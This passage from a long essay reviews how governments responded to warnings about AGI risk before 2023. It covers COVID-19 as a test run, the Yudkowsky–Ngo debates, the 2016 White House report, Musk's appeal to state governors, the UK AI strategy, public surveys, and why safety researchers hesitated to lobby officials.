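She concluded that slow takeoff might not be much safer than fast takeoff unless more competent institutions were in place by then. One reader objected that the pandemic had created many new problems, such as those in supply chains, whereas the causes of AI misbehaviour would probably stay much the same as systems became more powerful, but conceded that governments had also failed at problems they already knew about. A later, slightly more hopeful comment under the post noted that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, so institutions might improve with practice, at least at handling dangers similar to those they had already faced.

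Sammy Martin agreed that planning had been terrible. But in June 2020, in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, he wrote that he and many others had failed to predict how strongly governments and the public would react once the danger was obvious. British government advisers had been almost certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than they expected. On 1 March the LessWrong writer Wei Dai had predicted between 190 and 760 million deaths. A few months later the forecasting group Good Judgment gave a 1 percent chance of more than 80 million.

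Martin's best evidence was the average number of people each patient infected. An outbreak grows while this number stays above 1. It started at about 3 or 4, and European lockdowns pushed it down to between 0.6 and 0.8. In the United States, which had little coordinated strategy, it hovered around 1 for months. Martin thought people were acting like a thermostat, becoming careful when cases rose and careless when cases fell. He called the underlying reaction the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, roughly "we who are about to die don't want to". It needs no planning, so it works even in badly governed countries, but it starts late and fades once the threat recedes.

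In his sketch of how this might look with AI, warning signs grow slightly every day for a couple of years while safety researchers raise the alarm and officials say there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly, and governments impose bans and restrictions just before the crisis or just too late. Much depends on how fast the danger grows. He argued that the measures countries took against COVID-19 would have stopped it if each infected person had infected only 1.5 to 2 others at the start, and would have been hopeless if the number had been 8.

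A commenter gave a good reason not to apply this to AI. Staying at home protected the person who did it as well as everyone else, but a company that stops training a profitable model bears the cost itself, and nearly all the benefit goes to others. Martin also acknowledged that people have old instincts about disease and none about AI. In a reply to the post, Schubert said the effect was closely related to sleepwalk bias.

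In a long written exchange in late 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who was working on plans for governing AI, discussed how governments would react to AGI. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb was that government would do exactly the wrong thing in some specific way that nobody could predict. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which had stopped hospitals from using their own COVID-19 tests while the government's official tests were giving bad results. Ngo said one could equally conclude from the same events that governments will restrict new technology at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of large harm.

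Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. He said governments that cautious would have agreed on a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous or better at spreading. When Ngo asked what could have led anyone to forecast the lockdowns, Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't realised they were an option. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had selected the pessimistic interpretations, but was not making a forecast of his own.

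He later defended the point more carefully, arguing that strong forces had held back nuclear power, vaccines, genetic engineering and geoengineering. Those forces were not rational, or they would have made restricting gain-of-function research a priority, though they did get it banned for a time. This suggests that governments might regulate AI heavily rather than neglect it, though not necessarily wisely.

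### The argument from gain-of-function research

Soares built his October 2022 argument on the same example. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists to do everything they could to make governments sane about biological risks, because this was a practice run for AI. A year and a half later he judged that the practice run had failed. The community had made what he called a valiant effort but achieved "approximately nothing", and governments were still paying for research that made matters worse and putting no serious money into what might help.

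The argument depends on AI being the harder problem. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so nobody could ask for a stronger warning. Stopping the research would also have been easy. Governments often fund it themselves, and in Soares's account its only real supporters were about half a dozen researchers who thought it was cool and might be useful. AI has vast commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. If governments couldn't manage the easy problem after a disaster, he argued, they would not manage the hard one after a mere warning. Anyone who still expected a warning shot to make governments act had to explain why reasonable people would be so much more persuasive in 2041 than in 2021.

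Kokotajlo replied that governments can fail at an easy thing and manage a harder one. Other readers, looking for examples, suggested that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had probably been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because far more countries had a strong reason to want the bomb. If so, failure on the easier problem does not imply failure on the harder one. In the same discussion, one participant recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them", as with chemical weapons and human cloning. That is less encouraging for AGI, which many people want.

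The commenter who accused Soares of ignoring political science listed other successes besides Y2K and asteroid tracking, including the response to the 11 September attacks and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and destroy their weapons. The commenter thought it was more useful to ask what makes governments act. Leaders do more when the danger threatens them personally, when the harm would be sudden, when there is a good political story and when ready-made options and influential advisers are available. Few of these conditions applied to gain-of-function research, and scientists disagreed about whether it had anything to do with the pandemic, so many officials may never have seen COVID-19 as a warning about laboratories.

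Warning shots in general are easy to dismiss. A reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quoted an argument the writer Gwern made in 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved alarmingly. Gwern argued that people have to infer that an event is a warning shot and can't simply observe it. By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so anyone who wants to can call the event a minor bug.

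Readers also questioned whether Soares's experiment had taken place. The British participant mentioned earlier had published a paper for government on managing risks and found officials willing to change their minds. Hardly anyone else seemed to be trying, and nobody in the thread had listed the campaigns behind the valiant effort. The participant acknowledged that this might have been luck, or that the United States might be harder to influence.

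The best American evidence was that Congress dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's spending plans. A former senior official told one commenter that the White House could not fight for money that voters were not demanding. Democratic leaders had also asked members of Congress for their top three priorities, and apparently few or none chose preparedness. Another reader pointed to smaller sums, such as $0.5 billion and $2 billion, that still seemed to be going ahead or under discussion. This looks much more like an ordinary political defeat than like leaders being unable to understand a danger. Soares also declared failure early by the standards of other campaigns. The commenter who heard from the official said that activists normally allow 6 to 10 years to get a major law passed, and that one foundation had spent eight years and $100 million on the campaign that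 helped Medicare win the right to negotiate drug prices.

### Was AGI simply too hard?

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, replied that the critics had misread the argument. He said Soares was not using COVID-19 to prove that governments never do anything right, because Soares thought AGI was too hard for them even at their past best. Bensinger argued that resting much hope on governments would require clear signs that outsiders could make at least one government perform better than any ever had. The pandemic was probably the last good chance to look for such signs before AGI, he said, and the community had not even got governments to do as well as they had on Y2K. He still thought trying to improve policy was worthwhile, but he preferred plans that would still work if governments failed.

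This defence makes Soares's position more consistent, but his argument would then depend almost entirely on how hard AGI is, which is a question about technology. Evidence that leaders act on warnings would not affect the argument.

In a second conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed that question using the example of nuclear weapons. Ngo suggested that a 1930s version of Yudkowsky, told how the next 80 years would go, would have called the story "insanely optimistic". This Yudkowsky would have extrapolated technological trends, expected people to build bombs in their back yards within 30 years, and thought governments too incompetent to stop them. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well because the great powers got serious and stopped fighting the largest wars they could.

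But he thought they had been lucky with the technology. Not every country can mine uranium, and the centrifuges that enrich it were hard to build outside the most developed countries. Nobody gains from starting a nuclear war. He thought AGI would be like a bomb that produces more gold the higher you turn its dial, until at some unmarked setting it ignites the atmosphere. Better software would also keep reducing the hardware needed to build it.

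Ngo accepted that AI would be harder to control because it is so much more useful. He hoped that the details of how people build AI would offer governments more ways to influence it, as the details of uranium enrichment had for arms control. For example, few people had thought of limiting computing power before modern machine learning. Yudkowsky denied that complicated things are generally easier to control, but he saw a valid argument about computer chips, because so few companies can make the most advanced ones.

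Carl Shulman, who joined the conversation, added a case where governments had responded and achieved little. The treaty banning biological weapons had no provisions for verification, because the major powers did not care much about those weapons, and it allowed "defensive" research that was practically as bad as the offensive kind. The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons included verification, and it worked. He said the AI equivalent of the biological treaty would be governments signing a pleasant statement of safety principles and then building dangerous AGI anyway. Yudkowsky found this extremely plausible.

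A commenter from MIRI, replying to Soares's post, thought a warning shot might make things worse. The commenter defined a warning shot as an event about as sudden as the 11 September attacks and at least a tenth as shocking and deadly, and put the chance of one ever happening at 12 percent. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2050, the commenter estimated that a warning shot in 2023 would have an 85 percent chance of making no major difference, a 12 percent chance of making things a lot worse and a 3 percent chance of making them a lot better. Frightened governments might slow the most careful developers more than the reckless ones, or decide that AI was so powerful they should build it themselves. The commenter described all the numbers as very unreliable. Still, some of the pessimism was about governments reacting badly, as in Hobbhahn's scenario of useless laws, rather than failing to react.

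### Yudkowsky's forecast

The plainest prediction of inaction came from Yudkowsky, who said in his first conversation with Ngo that the simplest guess about how governments would react to AGI was "They don't." On this guess, they would prepare before anybody died about as well as they had prepared for the mortgage crisis before any mortgages defaulted. He wasn't sure this was more than 50 percent likely. But he did think it more than 50 percent likely that any single government, such as the American or British one, would react in advance with no better coordination than it had to pandemics before 2020 or mortgage defaults before 2007. He thought two cabinet officials from different countries might have a high-level discussion.

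He thought the most anyone could hope for was something like the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union installed a direct line between their leaders and both worked to avoid steps that might lead to a full nuclear exchange. He doubted that modern governments could do even that if the line did not already exist.

Precedents gave some support to the expectation that governments would ignore AGI risk until too late. Leaders had repeatedly failed to prepare for dangers that experts had described to them, and Muehlhauser, Sinick and Krakovna had all found examples without much difficulty. Nobody could work out how often this happens, because each side chose its own cases. In most of these cases, governments eventually did a great deal, such as rescuing banks, closing whole economies and phasing out CFCs. That record fits "insufficient response" much better than "no response". Governments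 came closest to real inaction on gain-of-function research, a small field that most voters had never heard of.

Ngo also asked whether Yudkowsky's ceiling would still apply in a world that had seen a century's worth of change in a decade and become ten times richer. Yudkowsky did not expect to see such a world. He thought AGI would kill everyone before self-driving cars were on sale. His forecast about governments, like his pessimism about civilization in 2013, relied heavily on how much warning he expected. Someone who expected years of visible, disruptive AI before AGI had much less reason to share that forecast.

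## What had governments said and done about AGI before 2023?

Officials had already written about AGI when Yudkowsky guessed in 2021 that governments would not react to it. Their writing is more direct evidence on the "no response" claim than government responses to banking crises or pandemics, though most of it is brief and little action followed.

### The White House in 2016

The fullest statement came from the United States. In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of workshops on AI and a working group of officials. One workshop, held with Carnegie Mellon University that June, covered safety and control. The office also asked for public comments and received 161. A committee of officials gave its conclusions that October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

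The committee described an intelligence explosion that could leave people extinct or without control of their future. But it concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", and gave two reasons.

One was timing, as the committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that AGI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, President Obama's science adviser John Holdren and chief technology officer Megan Smith called AGI "very unlikely" within 20 years. Past forecasts had made officials wary. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

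The other reason was that the committee thought the right policies for the near-to-medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It wanted governments to tackle the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and to pay for some research on longer-term ones.

The argument about timing fits badly with evidence the committee itself cited. In a survey of AI researchers, half had said AGI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, then 24 years away. The committee called such predictions highly uncertain, but that is also a reason to doubt predictions that AGI is far off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) listed surveys of researchers with median dates from 2040 to 2061 and found little consensus. It also argued that unlikely catastrophes deserve precautions, just as a city may require earthquake-resistant buildings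 even if an earthquake is fairly unlikely.

The policy argument is better, because nobody in 2016 could have written a rule that would make AGI safe. But it holds only if preparation can wait until the danger is closer, which MIRI disputed.

Officials also heard scepticism from outside government, as the public comments excerpted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) show. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it. Sven Koenig, for a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, said that superintelligence was decades away and might never happen. The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed "hypothetical fears of rogue AI", and Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios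 belonged in science fiction and high-school debating clubs.

A few comments disagreed. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for research on how to align AI with its users' values, to avoid having to react to serious problems afterwards. Manuel Beltran of Boeing thought AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". But the main professional bodies in the field had advised the government that there was no hurry, and it took their advice.

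Obama said much the same in a *Wired* interview published, according to MIT News, on 12 October 2016, the date on the committee's covering letter. He thought general AI was "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. He also thought it somewhat prudent to choose benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. If it took three or five decades, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and figure it out. Muehlhauser had made a similar argument for hope in 2013. By one account, Obama had also asked his scientific advisers about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* near the end of his presidency, and concluded that the threat needed no attention because it was not immediate.

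The committee did take up the idea of benchmarks. It had asked researchers how a government might recognise that AGI was getting close, and received three kinds of answer:

- One system handles broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that does all the housework as well as a person.
- A single method replaces the separate methods that researchers then used for different problems.
- Researchers solve a specific technical problem, most often "transfer learning", in which a system applies what it learned on one task to new ones. The committee's example was a system that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to write Russian poetry.

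It recommended that a subcommittee track these milestones and report regularly to senior officials, that the government watch for them in other countries, and that companies keep the government informed of any they expected to reach soon. It also warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made companies more secretive. This was a modest version of the advance planning that readers of Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay would suggest a year later. The administration that made these recommendations had only about three months left in office.

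MIRI called the outcome "very promising". But Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), objected to a passage noting that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought a better comparison was the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain, and suspected that the officials knew this but did not want to alarm the public. A simpler explanation is that they were excited about AI and wanted more of it. Obama's chief economist, Jason Furman, had said that July that his biggest worry about AI was not having enough of it.

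### Musk's appeal to the governors

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known public attempt to change officials' minds. In July 2017, he told a meeting of American state governors in Rhode Island that if governments waited for something to go wrong before regulating AI, they would act too late (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization'*).

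Musk argued that regulation normally begins only after something causes harm. The public protests, companies resist, and after many years a new agency takes charge (e-Discovery Team, *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*). He thought this delay had been tolerable for cars, aircraft and drugs because none of them could destroy civilization. He also thought companies could not slow down by themselves, since shareholders would ask why a rival was moving faster, while a regulator could tell all of them to pause at once. But he believed AI seemed too "ethereal" for people to react to until they saw robots killing people in the street.

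John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, was impressed by Musk's warning about AI. In KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he said that you could have heard a pin drop and that he had thought about it more than anything else he heard that weekend. He wanted governors of both parties to work on possible solutions. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, was surprised that Musk would regulate AI "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". Both governors pressed Musk for details. According to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*, he answered that government should first understand the technology better. This was sensible advice, but it gave governors who wanted to act little to put in a bill.

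By September 2018 Musk had given up. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, but that this had been "futile" and "nobody listened". He pointed out that car makers had fought off compulsory seat belts for more than a decade even though the evidence was obvious.

Musk's own account was less bleak in places. Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan shares "2050 documentary" clip of Elon Musk warning governors* quotes him at greater length, including on his meeting with Obama, who "certainly listened". Musk's complaint was that listening had led to nothing. He was also an awkward messenger, because he ran companies that were developing AI and most AI researchers who spoke publicly disagreed with him. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, told reporters that people who feared a robot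 takeover were attributing human urges to machines. A governor who heard both men and did nothing may have considered the warning and sided with LeCun as the better-qualified expert.

### Laws, commissions and declarations

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act, the most ambitious attempt to regulate the technology up to that time. The draft based its rules on a system's intended use, with strict requirements for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It had no rules for general-purpose models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before. Because such models had no particular intended use, their developers could fall outside the strict requirements. Someone worried about AGI could reasonably have taken this as evidence that even the keenest regulators were focused on the wrong risks.

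The Commission's draft began a long negotiation. During 2022 the member states worked on provisions for general-purpose AI, and they included some in the version they agreed on 6 December. ChatGPT had come out less than a week earlier, so most of the drafting must have happened before its release.

The US National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, delivered its final report in March 2021. The commission's main fear was that America would lose a technological race with China, and it called for much more federal spending on AI research. It also urged the United States to affirm that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. This recommendation addressed the serious danger of people trusting machines too much, but not the danger of machines escaping human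 control.

Elsewhere, governments issued only declarations. In 2018 California's legislature passed a nonbinding resolution endorsing the Asilomar principles, which were drawn up at a conference on beneficial AI. One of the principles calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks. At the United Nations, governments discussed autonomous weapons for years, and in 2021 the secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an agreement on digital technology that could promote regulation of AI in line with shared values. Neither UN effort was mainly about AGI.

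### The British exception

The clearest sign of interest came in September 2021, when the UK government published its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan. The government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals conflict with people's. It conceded that AGI might seem like science fiction, but said concern about it was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". It also said it was critical to watch how the technology developed and to steer it in a "human-aligned direction".

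Ministers said the Office for AI, a small team that coordinated AI policy, would organise work across government to assess long-term risks, including whether officials had enough technical expertise. They promised more precise and timely monitoring of AI progress. They also mentioned the National Security and Investment Act, which lets the government block or impose conditions on company takeovers, as a way to deal with a few worrying actors.

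In its 2021 AI strategy, the UK government's "first focus" was on systems that already existed, and most of the strategy was about skills, investment and adoption. In 2018 ministers had agreed with the House of Lords that a blanket law on AI would be inappropriate and that existing regulators should handle it in their own sectors. The 2021 strategy reopened that question and offered three alternatives, none of them designed for a system that might escape its makers' control: remove some existing rules, keep the sector-by-sector approach, or add principles that applied across all sectors.

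Ministers promised to settle the matter in a white paper, a formal statement of policy, in early 2022, but missed the date. In July 2022 they published an action plan and a policy paper, which Digital Watch's *UK government issues AI action plan and outlines AI regulatory approaches* summarises. The proposed principles would not be law at first, and regulators were to prefer guidance and voluntary measures. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, counted six principles, which different regulators would apply flexibly. By the end of 2022, the government had named the risk and promised to assess it, but its white paper was most of a year late. The white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (UK government, 2023), reached Parliament on 29 March 2023.

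### What the public thought

American voters were not demanding more. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for GovAI, an AI governance research centre that was then part of Bostrom's institute. Each person rated some of 15 possible global risks. On average, respondents put the likelihood of "harmful consequences of AI" at 45 percent, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest. Natural disasters were highest, at 69 percent. AI scored 2.29 for impact, above only the failure to address climate change, at 2.25. Weapons of mass destruction scored highest, at 3.04.

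People also worried about more familiar problems with AI. Of 13 AI governance challenges, they thought surveillance and digital manipulation were the most likely to affect many Americans. A critical failure of an AI system ranked last in importance.

A politician reading these figures would have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe would win no votes. But low rankings in a survey are a poor guide to how people will react once a danger feels real. The same respondents ranked the spread of infectious diseases fourth from the bottom for likelihood, less than two years before COVID-19.

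Other answers suggested support for regulation. About 82 percent of Americans agreed that AI and robots should be carefully managed, compared with 88 percent across the European Union. That statement is very easy to agree with, however, and respondents had little faith in the federal government to manage AI, trusting it less than Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Plausibly, the public had no strong view about catastrophic AI risk and would accept restrictions if given a reason.

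### Was inaction the natural reading?

The expectation that governments would ignore AGI risk fit their record. At the end of 2022, no major government had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk. Companies had said openly for years that they were trying to build AGI, and officials treated them much like other technology companies. In 2021 one effective altruist found this baffling, remarking that a company claiming to build a private nuclear arsenal would surely have drawn attention. Officials most likely took the talk of AGI for marketing. Someone pointed out in reply that governments were almost as calm about SpaceX's plans to settle Mars and about start-ups promising nearly unlimited energy from fusion.

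The expectation was less natural as a forecast, because both of the White House's reasons for waiting depended on AGI being far away. If experts changed their minds, or the milestones started to arrive, the same reasoning would support a different policy. By late 2022 language models had arguably reached two of the three kinds of milestone, because a single method could translate, write poetry and answer questions about almost anything. A new administration did not have to consult its predecessor's list, but the list showed what officials had once said would get their attention.

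Some people in the safety community read the record this way. In a December 2022 discussion, one of them argued that the obstacle was that scientists and policymakers thought the risk was too speculative to outweigh the gains from AI. If most of them came to believe the risk was high, the person said, governments could spend tens of billions of dollars on safety research, as they already did on computer chips. This person was not optimistic that it would happen soon, but attributed governments' indifference to expert opinion rather than to a fixed trait of governments.

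We think the British sentence about non-aligned AGI was the most important sign that pessimists underrated. A government had put the concern in an official strategy 14 months before ChatGPT, with no disaster to prompt it and little demand from voters, which made it hard to argue that officials couldn't take the subject seriously. People in the community noticed the sentence at the time, and they could fairly reply that it had led to almost nothing. Pessimists had a stronger case that officials would act late and weakly, since those 14 months had produced a policy paper that relied on voluntary measures.

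## Why did some people avoid drawing governments' attention to AGI?

Officials heard little about catastrophic AI risk before 2023, probably in part because few of the people most worried about it tried to tell them. Some had no interest in politics. Others considered raising the alarm but decided that it could do more harm than good. Expecting governments to do nothing made that decision easier. If a useful response is very unlikely, even a modest chance of a harmful one is a good reason to keep quiet, though keeping quiet makes a useful response even less likely.

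### How strong was the norm?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, described the norm most fully. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she wrote that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down, although they generally agreed that nobody should speed it up. In her parody of the conversation, some people set out to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness and give up after a decade and a half. When somebody suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they reply that this would involve coordinating a lot of people and they aren't delusional. Grace thought they held the two projects to very different standards.

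Besides lobbying governments, her subject included cutting funding, moving researchers to safer work, and halting some kinds of research until there was good evidence they were safe. She accepted that people discussed some of these under other names, or as things to do later, but she thought serious consideration of slowing AI now was missing. She agreed with an earlier LessWrong post that there had been a "quasi-taboo", but warned that she had only a "one-person window" into a large community and that things might be different in Washington.

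The replies to that earlier post suggest that "taboo" was too strong. Its writer had argued that people who expected AGI to kill everyone should try to persuade leading AI researchers to stop. One reader said the idea wasn't taboo at all, having discussed it with various people for five years. Another felt inhibited from even thinking about it, in a way that was hard to put into words. The writer withdrew the word "taboo" and said the idea had just seemed to meet a lot of weird resistance. But the post was very popular, and someone wondered whether there had really been a consensus against the idea or people had only assumed there was one.

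Akash Wasil ran into a similar attitude in 2023, while working on AI governance at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit. He wanted to talk to congressional staff about AI risk and first consulted 10 to 20 people in the field, he recalled in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. The vast majority had never spoken to congressional staff, and none had discussed AI risk with them. Many told him such work was important and neglected. Most were unsure what he should do, several were in favour, especially if he used particular tactics, and one fairly prominent person explicitly told him not to go.

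He went anyway, with his employer's approval. Rumours then spread that he had acted without consulting others, which he thought was untrue. He found the culture among AI safety people in Washington too dismissive of newcomers, and said it discouraged him from telling officials plainly what he believed.

Grace and Wasil each described the people they happened to know, and no survey measured the norm. Wasil also asked after ChatGPT had made the subject respectable, so people may have been more cautious a year earlier. But the two accounts fit together. Few people forbade drawing governments' attention to AGI, and most simply didn't do it.

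### Would a warning start a race?

An attention hazard is harm caused merely by pointing powerful people to a dangerous possibility. AGI is an obvious candidate because explaining why it is dangerous requires explaining how powerful it would be, and an official may remember only its power.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom and two colleagues at his Oxford institute argued that developers competing to be first would spend less on safety research, be less willing to accept delays for testing, and avoid any method of control that made their systems slower or weaker. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about talk of a race as well as the race itself. They thought such talk could encourage people to cut corners on safety and could increase the risk of conflict. They asked how researchers should respond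 and looked for ways to describe the rush to build AI that would encourage collaboration. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that the mere possibility of a decisive advantage could set off an arms race between states.

The fear that governments would pursue AGI themselves has some basis. In 2024 an American congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts.

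But silence could not prevent a race that governments had other reasons to join. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that the race rhetoric already reflected real changes, such as China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. By 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI was more worried about China than about losing control of machines. If safety researchers kept quiet, officials could still hear from everyone else what they stood to gain from AGI, but they would be less likely to hear why racing to build it might kill them.

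Grace replied with a simple game. In an ordinary arms race, each side can build weapons at a cost of one unit, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. Building is always the better choice. She then added a 50 percent chance that building destroys everything, which costs each side ten units. The expected result for one side is:

| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
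|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

A side that builds alone loses one unit by building and has an equal chance of winning or losing ten, so its expected payoff is −1. Each side now does best by matching the other. If both hold back and trust each other to keep doing so, neither has a reason to start building.

With the same payoffs, building is always better if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, and holding back is always better if it is above 90 percent. In between, each side should do what the other does. Grace stressed that she had made up the payoffs, and the real thresholds could be very different. The game still shows why it is a mistake to treat every warning as an attention hazard. An official who believes that AGI would be decisive and only slightly dangerous has a reason to race, and a warning about the danger might remove that reason.

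Officials can believe that AGI will be powerful without believing that it will be dangerous. The White House committee described the danger in 2016 and set it aside. A warning that convinced officials only of AGI's power would make a race more likely. Warning them is therefore risky, but the risk depends heavily on who gives the warning and how persuasive they are about the danger.

### Careful rivals and useful friends

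Scott Alexander discussed this question on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2022, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried the post the next day. He compared the AI field to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon did "capabilities", Greenpeace did "safety", and everyone went to the same parties. DeepMind and OpenAI were the two biggest companies advancing AI, and they also had two of the biggest safety teams. Many people in AI safety thought the best hope was to delay superintelligent AI until somebody knew how to control it, but they were friends with the people building it.

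One alternative was to push for regulation. A person might do this because they trusted governments to regulate wisely, or only because they expected burdensome rules to hold the industry back. Alexander cited the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power, which had effectively stopped those industries.

He then gave reasons to dislike the idea, and Grace summarised and answered them. One was that pressure from the safety community would mostly slow developers in the United States, starting with the friendliest and most careful companies. Reckless companies or other countries would then reach AGI first, and their competence and values would decide the outcome. An agreement among all countries might avoid this, but some countries are large, frightening and hard to talk to.

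Grace built a rough model to test this intuition. Two developers each divide their effort between safety and speed, and one of them wins. Suppose that:

- AGI without adequate safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and a further 7 percent chance of fixing something mediocre in place.
- The rival puts everything into speed, and would be somewhat more likely to misuse a victory.
- A developer that moves from no safety work to full safety work sees its chance of winning fall from 50 percent to zero.
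- Half of any safety work also benefits the rival.

In Grace's model, the careful developer should put everything into safety, though most people would probably say it should race. Its safety work brings the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than a 50 percent chance of winning without any safety. Grace said that her models probably weren't very good and that the answer changed with the numbers. She claimed only that racing isn't obviously right.

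The model is less helpful for judging regulation because it compares safety work with speed, and a law that only slowed American companies might not produce any safety research for a rival to use. Her friends also doubted that the other side would use such research.

Grace pointed out that many countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, although both might make a country more competitive and no explicit agreement stopped them. In China, a scientist who used gene editing on babies went to prison. She concluded that when one country is cautious, others often are too. She also noted that if only fear of China keeps America from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. Alexander himself later played down the worry about foreign rivals. In his late 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The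 Race With China*, he argued that safety measures would affect the race too little to matter, and that nobody could even be sure whether they would help or hurt.

His other reason was that people who campaigned for slower AI would be "defecting" against the researchers building it, whose goodwill made it more likely that the companies took safety seriously. Grace quoted Steven Byrnes, who thought a campaign for regulation would fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. Byrnes also expected it to make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies and as "morons, weirdos, Luddites".

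A commenter on the earlier LessWrong post gave a more strategic version, which they had used for years to argue against confronting the industry. They argued that governments hardly limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists are nearly unanimous, and that AGI's only acknowledged experts were the industry's own engineers, as if the world had to rely on oil companies for warnings about carbon dioxide. Convincing the industry first would put safety advocates in a better position than climate campaigners, the commenter reasoned, so nobody should call for bans yet. The commenter had since changed their mind, partly because AGI now seemed about a decade closer.

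Grace rejected the word "defecting". She argued that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that the median respondent in a survey of machine learning researchers had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 percent. Nobody has a moral right to endanger everyone else, she argued, so asking researchers to be careful breaks no agreement. She thought people who feared retaliation should say "we might get punished", which is a practical worry that can be weighed. She also pointed out that many people outside the safety community had a stake in the matter and no friendships to lose.

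The practical worry was reasonable for people who expected governments to do nothing, since that would leave the companies' own caution as the main protection. It was much weaker for anyone who thought governments might act, because a regulator can require every company to take precautions, including those whose staff never cared about safety. People who owe their jobs, friendships and access to an industry are also badly placed to judge how much its goodwill matters.

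### What would officials do with a warning?

Another objection was that officials could not regulate a technology they didn't understand. AGI did not exist, so nobody understood it well, and clumsy rules might miss the real danger. If campaigners also alarmed the public, people might demand useless measures that distracted from ones that would help.

Grace replied that slowing something down takes much less understanding than making it work. Badly designed rules usually leave many things a little slower than planned. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban supports her point that rules can hold back even very valuable technology. But her reply works only for people who want to slow AI in general, not for those who want officials to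 find the few dangerous projects and leave the rest alone.

Politicisation was also a risk, as in Hobbhahn's scenario. Wasil pointed out that in 2023 any American law needed support from both parties, because Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans the House. He worried that AI risk might become partisan, but found that most congressional offices had not yet made up their minds. If a subject is going to become partisan, the best time to talk to both sides is before it does, and people who stay silent miss that chance.

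The most obvious reason was fear of looking foolish. Wasil said that before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many people believed they would seem weird or crazy if they talked to policymakers about extinction. He didn't know how true this had been. Someone who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 told him that "socially-inept" newcomers, including themselves, were a serious problem there. A bad meeting might damage more than the speaker's own reputation, since an official who found one person unconvincing might refuse to meet others with the same concern.

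The closest thing to a test is the roughly 50 to 70 meetings Wasil had with congressional staff in May and June 2023, mostly with junior or mid-level people who handled legislation. He had expected them to think extinction risk sounded like science fiction, but most had no strong opinion and were grateful for someone who could explain what a large language model was. Some said they were already worried about AI systems like Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Two of his contacts introduced him to members of Congress.

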